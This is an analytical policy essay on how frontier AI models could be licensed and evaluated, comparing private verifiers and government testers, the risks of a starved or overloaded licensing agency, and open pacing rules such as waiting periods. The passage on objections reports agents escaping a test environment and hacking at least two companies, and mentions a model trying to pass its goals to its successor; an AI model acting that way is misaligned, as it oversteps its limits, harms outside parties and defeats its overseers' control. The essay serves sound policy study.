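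Hospitals would have lost access to thousands of devices if the old certificates had expired on schedule. Legislators let those devices stay on sale without the new review, provided that the manufacturer had applied by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. New devices still had to wait for review, so the shortage of reviewers delayed new products as well as the stricter checks on old ones. The same thing happened with diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV. The share needing a notified body rose from about 8% to about 80%, and the EU extended those deadlines twice.

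A frontier AI law would face this problem if it covered models already on the market. If no assessor was free to examine a model that millions of people used, the company could not realistically withdraw it, so legislators would probably extend the deadline.

### Two plans for private AI evaluators

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework under which developers of the most capable models would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review it. These requirements would start six months after the law passed. The evaluator would see an unredacted report, have access to the developer's best models and publish its own conclusions, including any disagreements. The developer could restrict only the release of confidential information.

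Anthropic offers several options for what the government could do next. One would let an agency act if a developer had skipped the evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had too little time, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency would then depend on a private evaluator to find a dangerous model, even if the agency's staff had seen the danger first.

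The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides the work between two kinds of private firm. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its own published safety framework. Very large developers would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

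The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any weaknesses, and the verifier seven more to say whether the fixes were adequate. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have to report again within a week. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), adequate mitigation means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier broad discretion.

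Neither plan requires a private evaluator to approve each release, so a slow evaluator would usually leave the public with older information without delaying the release. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would roughly triple between six-monthly reports. The MONITOR Act, however, would require approval for each release, so a shortage of verifiers could delay new models, as the shortage of notified bodies delayed new devices.

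The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one begins a year after the government first licenses a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids setting a deadline before any qualified firm exists, but it also lets a delay in licensing postpone the duty. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the first licence came 20 months after the Act passed, as Europe's first designation did after its law passed, developers would have 32 months from the Act's passage before they needed a verifier.

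Read literally, the clause would also start the compliance period for every very large developer once a single verifier opened, even if that verifier had room for only one client. If no others had opened a year later, the remaining developers would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A court or official would probably excuse them, and Congress might postpone the requirement.

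### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that picks its evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and large developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. For verifiers, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. But the developer would still decide whether to hire the same firm again, so a verifier with only one or two clients could lose much of its income by being strict.

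Supporters think competition and licensing would keep verifiers honest. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that developers would avoid firms known to be slow or incompetent, and that the government could revoke a biased firm's licence. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also emphasises that verifiers would compete and could lose their licences. Competition would probably make reviews faster and cheaper, but it is less likely to make them stricter because the customer is the company under review.

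The threat of losing the licence is more convincing. Under the July text, the government must revoke a firm's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A verifier would have a strong reason to list every weakness it could find. But if only three or four firms held licences, revoking one would leave that firm's clients without a verifier. Officials might hesitate to revoke it, or might go ahead and create a queue like Europe's.

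Anthropic suggests that policymakers explore ways to weaken the ties between developers and evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Policymakers could also consider licensing evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. On evaluator independence, the proposal firmly requires only that a developer engage a qualified, independent evaluator.

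A large experiment in India supports the idea. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

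The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. AI evaluations are also much harder to repeat than pollution readings. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) says evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build. Two honest evaluators might reach different conclusions about the same model, so it would be hard to prove that a third had been lenient. The agency would need its own skilled staff to repeat the tests, and the 737 MAX shows the risk of a supervisor having too few.

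### Why not use government evaluators?

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many cases to handle themselves. For example, private firms check the security of the cloud services that the American government buys. With so few developers, the institute argues, government evaluators could start sooner, would be easier to keep independent, and would be closer to the classified information that some tests need. The institute made this argument against OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI would certify private assessors, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. It applies less to Anthropic's framework, under which government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

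The estimated workload supports the institute's view, at least for releases. If each of five developers submitted three models a year for the large test estimated earlier, the 15 tests would take 1,455 evaluator-weeks, or about 33 people working full time. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI includes 39 people for testing and monitoring. CAISI's present staff could not run these tests alongside their other work, but the government would need far fewer than the FAA's 10,000 extra employees.

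One reply is that the number of developers understates the number of reviews. The institute accepts that the volume could grow as companies produce more versions and use more of them internally, and it considers a mix of public and private assessment reasonable. If each of the five developers had 12 versions a year that needed the large test, the government would need more than 130 people for testing, which is still possible but close to the whole staff of IFP's equipped centre.

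King gives a different reason for using private firms. He says they could attract people who would not join the government and could change their methods without waiting for new legislation. He would keep CAISI as a source of testing methods and give it more money. A third reply is that a private evaluator with a right to publish would be harder to silence than CAISI has been. It could still face political pressure, because under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee at the Commerce Department would decide which verifiers kept their licences.

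The House draft of the SAFE AI Act follows the institute's approach by placing government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would be easier to hold accountable than an aircraft maker's authorised employees, since the government would pay them. But they would work every day beside the people they were judging, so the agency might need to rotate them between companies. Rotation would reduce some of the familiarity that makes reviews faster.

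### Whether private firms add evaluators

Private assessors shorten the queue only if they bring in people who would not otherwise be testing models for the government. The Institute for Security and Technology says a pool of qualified AI auditors does not meaningfully exist today, and most of the relevant experts work for the developers. In the short run, new firms would therefore have to recruit from the developers, one another or government.

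King expects the new verifiers to attract former AI company engineers, insurance industry veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. Engineers who leave a developer would add to the number of independent evaluators, but people who leave a safety institute such as CAISI or UK AISI would only move from government to private review. Federal pay limits would make it hard for CAISI to keep its staff.

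How much private review helps depends on where the firm gets its staff. The two-team agency from the queueing examples receives 24 applications a year and can review 26. If a private firm hires one of the teams, and the agency's remaining team spends a week checking each of the firm's reviews, the two teams can complete only about 23 reviews a year, so the backlog keeps growing. If the firm instead recruits a new team from AI companies, the three teams can complete about 36 a year, even with the checks.

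Private firms could hire some people the government can't. Foreign nationals without a security clearance and specialists who would not accept a federal salary could do unclassified tests. But a former OpenAI engineer who still held shares in the company would have a conflict of interest at a private verifier too. Anthropic would also require evaluators to protect any sensitive access they received, so each small firm might need its own expensive security.

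The number of licensed firms could also overstate capacity. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the result. This is a sensible way to share scarce experts, but five verifiers might all send their biology questions to the same small laboratory. Developers would then have to wait for that laboratory, however many verifiers had licences.

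Competition for auditors has already begun. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed that each would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month. Missing the date carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, will be looking for auditors in the same four weeks.

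AI companies can probably all find a firm willing to review their models, but finding one that can test a frontier model well is harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply plenty of people to check whether a company has followed its own procedures, but far fewer people can tell whether those procedures would stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits could use staff from the accounting and consulting firms, leaving the specialists free to work for the verifiers and CAISI.

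Anthropic and OpenAI both want public money to help new evaluation organisations get started. The money would be most useful if it paid to train people who don't yet work in the field, such as biologists and security researchers, because otherwise CAISI could end up funding organisations that hire away its own staff.

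## The case for and against starving an AI licensing agency to slow AI

People who want AI to develop more slowly could support a strict licensing law and then keep the agency too small to approve models quickly. Nobody seems to have proposed this publicly.

Writers on online forums about AI risk have come closest to proposing this. In the LessWrong post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, the pseudonymous Norman Borlaug argued that people worried about AI had almost completely ignored ways of buying time. Another forum user recommended the post as a case for "deliberate overregulation". But forum writers who favor overregulation usually imagine a large agency with vague rules and many duties, nearly the opposite of a starved one.

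Opponents of licensing also expect it to slow AI, but they see this as a drawback. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* objected that investors would hesitate to back companies that might not get a licence. In the debates over CAISI's budget, no member of Congress seems to have defended a small budget as a way to slow AI. That argument would make no sense now, because companies can release models without CAISI's approval.

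### Why someone might favour it

A long queue would delay every model, including those whose danger nobody can yet prove. It would slow AI without requiring people to agree on how dangerous a model must be before the government stops it. That agreement is hard to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk".

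Keeping a budget low may also be easier than passing a ban. A ban normally needs approval from both houses of Congress and the president, while a budget increase fails if Congress doesn't act on it, because a stopgap law continues the previous year's spending. Opponents of horse slaughter couldn't get a ban through Congress but won a spending-bill rider that barred paying the inspectors.

Supporters of slowing AI think the time gained would be very valuable. Borlaug's post quotes Kerry Vaughan, who describes a race between companies building advanced AI and researchers trying to make it safe, in which every day of delay helps the researchers. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues more modestly that slowing AI deserves at least some consideration, although people worried about human extinction have historically dismissed the idea.

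A commenter on the post thought slowing advanced AI would be bad if the AI turns out to be safe anyway, very good if it would be dangerous but more research could fix that, and irrelevant if research couldn't solve the problem. Another user replied that in that last case, slowing or stopping AI would be more important than ever.

In the earlier example of six companies that apply again after each clearance, an agency with two teams approves about 17 models a year. If a budget cut left it with one team, it would approve about 12, and the average time from filing to decision would rise from about five weeks to nearly 13. That 89-day wait is close to the top of the 60-to-90-day range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November for an explicit waiting period set by law.

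However, each application's delay would depend on luck. About one in eight would go straight into review, while nearly one in five would arrive behind at least four others and wait about 17 weeks for its review to start.

### What the strategy would need

Starving a licensing agency would slow AI only if the law made companies wait for the agency's decision, which OpenAI's deadline clause would not do. Of the three proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act most clearly requires approval before release. People who wanted to starve an agency would therefore have to get a licensing law passed first. A coalition strong enough to do that could probably write a delay into the law openly, which removes much of the reason to starve the agency.

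The licence would also have to cover training or internal use, because a halt in releases may do little to restrict a company's own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The company can still use a new model in its own research, though it has promised to wait 14 days before using one to make future models more capable.

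A long queue for release licences would leave every company using models that the public hadn't seen. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would prefer that the public get a model before companies use it for AI research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait long enough for that to happen, which would give society more time to respond.

Starving the agency would slow AI only if other officials left the decision to it. They didn't in 2026, when the administration held back Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order really created involuntary licensing. Officials who can impose such restrictions without CAISI can also lift them without it. An analysis in Lawfare warns that if the government has no settled role, its access to models will run through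 back channels.

A statute could limit this discretion by naming one office as the only approver, but Congress could later name another. Transformer reported in July that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and national security staff, so moving the work there could end a shortage fairly quickly.

Courts would be a smaller obstacle if Congress itself kept the budget low. In the Barr case, judges refused to hurry an FDA that was short of resources, but they warned that an agency acting in bad faith would have trouble defending its priorities. If officials at an AI agency wrote to one another about keeping the queue long, a company could use those messages in court. But legislators can generally vote for a small budget without justifying their motives to a judge.

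The budget would be harder to keep low, because the companies in the queue could offer to pay for more evaluators, as drug companies did in 1992. A fully equipped CAISI, as IFP describes it, would cost up to $84 million a year, or about $17 million each if five developers split the cost. Over three years, each developer's share would be about half a percent of the $10 billion that a company must spend on AI in that time to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Someone who wanted to keep the agency starved would have to persuade Congress to refuse the companies' money as well as to appropriate none itself.

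Determined legislators have sometimes resisted that kind of pressure. From July 2015 to May 2019, the US Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, had too few board members to approve deals above $10 million. Senators who opposed the bank had held up nominations, although Boeing and General Electric badly wanted it to resume large deals. This is the best precedent for stalling approvals that powerful companies want. But those companies could still export without the bank, and General Electric moved some work abroad to qualify for foreign export finance. Stopping their exports altogether would probably have provoked a much stronger reaction.

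The shortage might also end without new money. Graham reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses AI to shorten reviews, which shows that a regulator can automate some of its work. If an AI licensing agency's evaluators could do the same, anyone relying on a staff shortage to slow AI would have to keep cutting the agency's budget as the tools improved.

### Overloading an agency on purpose

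An agency can also fall behind because someone sends it more work. The effect is often less predictable than that of a budget cut.

Only companies with frontier models could flood the licensing queue itself, since an activist group can't afford to train one. A company could do it by filing many small variations on a model. In the two-team example with no limit on filings, an increase from 20 to 24 applications a year quadruples the mean wait. A leading company might accept that wait if it delayed rivals more. Newcomers would suffer most, because they would have no approved models to sell in the meantime. The agency could prevent much of this by limiting each company's pending applications, charging for each filing or reviewing a company's similar models together.

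Anyone can send public comments, and AI makes them very easy to write. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The commission still repealed the rules that December, seven months after proposing the repeal. An agency has to answer the significant points that commenters raise, but it can group identical comments and doesn't have to reply to each person.

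Public comments would also come at the wrong stage to slow AI. An agency usually seeks them when it writes general rules, and an AI agency would be unlikely to publish a company's confidential application for comment. If companies didn't need licences until the agency finished its rules, a flood of comments could delay the licensing system and let companies proceed without licences in the meantime.

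Lawsuits take more work to answer. A company can sue over a refusal, and opponents can challenge an approval if a court accepts that it harms them. Both kinds of case take lawyers and evaluators away from the next application. But an overloaded agency may give in to whoever is suing it. The Church of Scientology and its members brought more than 2,000 lawsuits against the Internal Revenue Service, which had refused the church a tax exemption. In 1993 the IRS granted the exemption in a settlement that ended the litigation. AI companies can afford far more litigation than groups that want to slow AI, so pressure from lawsuits would probably favour approval.

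### Objections and replies

An understaffed agency would be worse at finding dangerous models. The patent evidence suggests that reviewers with too little time may approve more applications, so cutting staff could weaken standards without causing much delay. Supporters of delay could reply that a late review is better than none, and that a regulator who cannot finish should make the company wait. That is true if evaluators keep their standards, but to do so, overworked staff would have to resist months of pressure from the richest AI companies with little evidence to support a refusal.

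Delay is also a crude response to a specific danger. The AI Futures Project says that a company that catches its model trying to pass its goals on to the next model should withdraw it until good safeguards are in place. Adding a few months to every application would not accomplish this. OpenAI stopped training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach forced the pause. If a company would rather continue, an agency needs capable evaluators to recognise when such a pause is necessary.

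The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research, but a starved agency would impose delay whenever applications piled up. A related objection in the forum discussion of Borlaug's post is that regulation that uses up a leading company's head start may leave it less time for the most useful work, if safety research becomes more productive as advanced AI gets closer. The counterargument is that some delay now is better than none later, particularly if nobody knows when the dangerous period will begin.

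Long waits for approval favour companies that can afford them. The Institute for Security and Technology compares evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. An established company could keep earning money from its approved models while the start-up ran out. Supporters of a slowdown might accept this, because a few large companies could coordinate on safety more easily than many competitors. But those companies would also have more influence over the agency, and the companies most willing to obey the rules could fall behind the least scrupulous ones.

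Development might also move abroad. According to Parekh, Amodei says US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new American generation were delayed by another three months and Chinese progress didn't change, a six-month lead would disappear in two generations. Another forum commenter feared that American officials would then remove the restrictions and speed up. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That reply is fairly convincing for companies that mostly imitate, but less so as they make more of their own discoveries.

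If the motive for understaffing the agency became known, people would have good reason to distrust it. Companies would suspect that a request for another test was an excuse for delay. Legislators might refuse to fund evaluators even when safety groups sincerely wanted them. OpenAI says in its June blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in who makes those decisions, but the principle doesn't depend on its motives. Voters can hold a legislator responsible for a published waiting period much more easily than for a queue that everyone blames on a staff shortage.

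Secrecy would make the mistakes of a covert slowdown hard to correct. This is true even if, as a defender might argue, legislators often underfund agencies without stating every reason and preventing a catastrophe matters more than candour. Suppose researchers found that a three-month delay was enough for the necessary safety work and that a six-month delay mainly helped foreign competitors. Supporters of the slowdown couldn't openly ask for the shorter delay, because they had never admitted to wanting the longer one.

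Opponents of regulation could vote for the same budget cuts as people who want to slow AI, wait for a backlog to build up, and then use it as their best argument for counting applications as approved after 60 days. Congress let reactors start under temporary licences when the nuclear regulator fell behind, and the EU kept old medical devices on sale when its private reviewers couldn't keep up. A longer queue would increase the risk that legislators remove the approval requirement, and the queue can't slow AI without it.

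A federal law could make this outcome worse by overriding state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides them before a federal system can function, neither state nor federal oversight will be operating. Budget cuts followed by automatic approval would leave much the same gap in oversight.

### Setting the pace openly

In a July 2026 open letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Zvi Mowshowitz emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and weren't asking for one immediately. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said that he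 and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

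In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes a narrower restriction, under which a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. His plan would also let government or licensed private testers block internal training as well as releases, and would bar companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching improvements in safety and security.

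Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January.

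To see how different waits might affect development, suppose the next model would take 26 weeks to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work either two or ten times as fast. Researchers use the old model until the wait ends, then switch to the new one.

| Legal wait | Development time if the new model doubles research speed | Development time if it makes research ten times as fast |
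|---|---|---|
| None | 13 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 14 days | 14 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 60 days | 17.3 weeks | 10.3 weeks |
| 90 days | 19.4 weeks | 14.2 weeks |

If the new model doubles research speed, a 90-day wait makes development about 50% longer. If research becomes ten times as fast, the same wait makes development more than five times as long. The rule therefore slows development proportionally most when AI is improving itself fastest, whereas the delay from a queue depends on how many companies have applied.

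The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. It argues that even people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept this rule, because it would have less effect if they are right. The group also suggests directly limiting how companies use their computing power. They might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

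Another of its options is to cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. Private assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The group considers this the best option if the assessors are good, because a company could go faster by becoming safer. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates and that a government could misuse such subjective judgments against a company it disliked. Rules on computing power would be harder to misuse because they would apply equally to every frontier company.

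All of these rules would need people to enforce them. With a waiting period, auditors would have to determine whether a model was significantly more capable than its predecessor and whether anyone had used it for forbidden research, which is often hard to distinguish from permitted safety work. If the agency lost staff, companies would find it easier to cheat, but an honest company would wait no longer than before.

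A published cap would limit the number of approvals instead. In the example with six companies, two approvals each per year would total 12, about the same as the starved agency with one team. But the government could employ three teams to test those 12 models, so the slower pace wouldn't require weaker reviews. Legislators would have to decide how many approvals a newcomer got. They could give each company the same number, hold a lottery, or auction the approvals. An auction would favour the richest developers, while equal shares might encourage a company to split itself in two.

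| Way of slowing AI | What determines the delay | Effect of losing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starved licensing agency | Staff, number of applications and luck | Longer waits, weaker reviews or both |
| 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build the next | A period fixed by law | Easier for companies to cheat |
| Only older models in AI research | The minimum age of the model | Easier for companies to cheat |
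| Limits on computing power | The share left for improving models | Fewer checks on how companies use their computers |
| Ceiling on risk | The assessors' estimates | Less reliable estimates if the assessors lose staff |
| Published cap on approvals | The number of places | Weaker reviews, or delays if the agency can't fill the places |

Open proposals to slow AI have met plenty of resistance. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest plan. His first essay on pacing, in September, had won support from Altman and Elon Musk, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A legal wait enforced by outside auditors would answer part of that objection. Legislators would still have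 to decide how long the wait should be, whether 60 days, 90 days or another period, and the companies would lobby them over its length.
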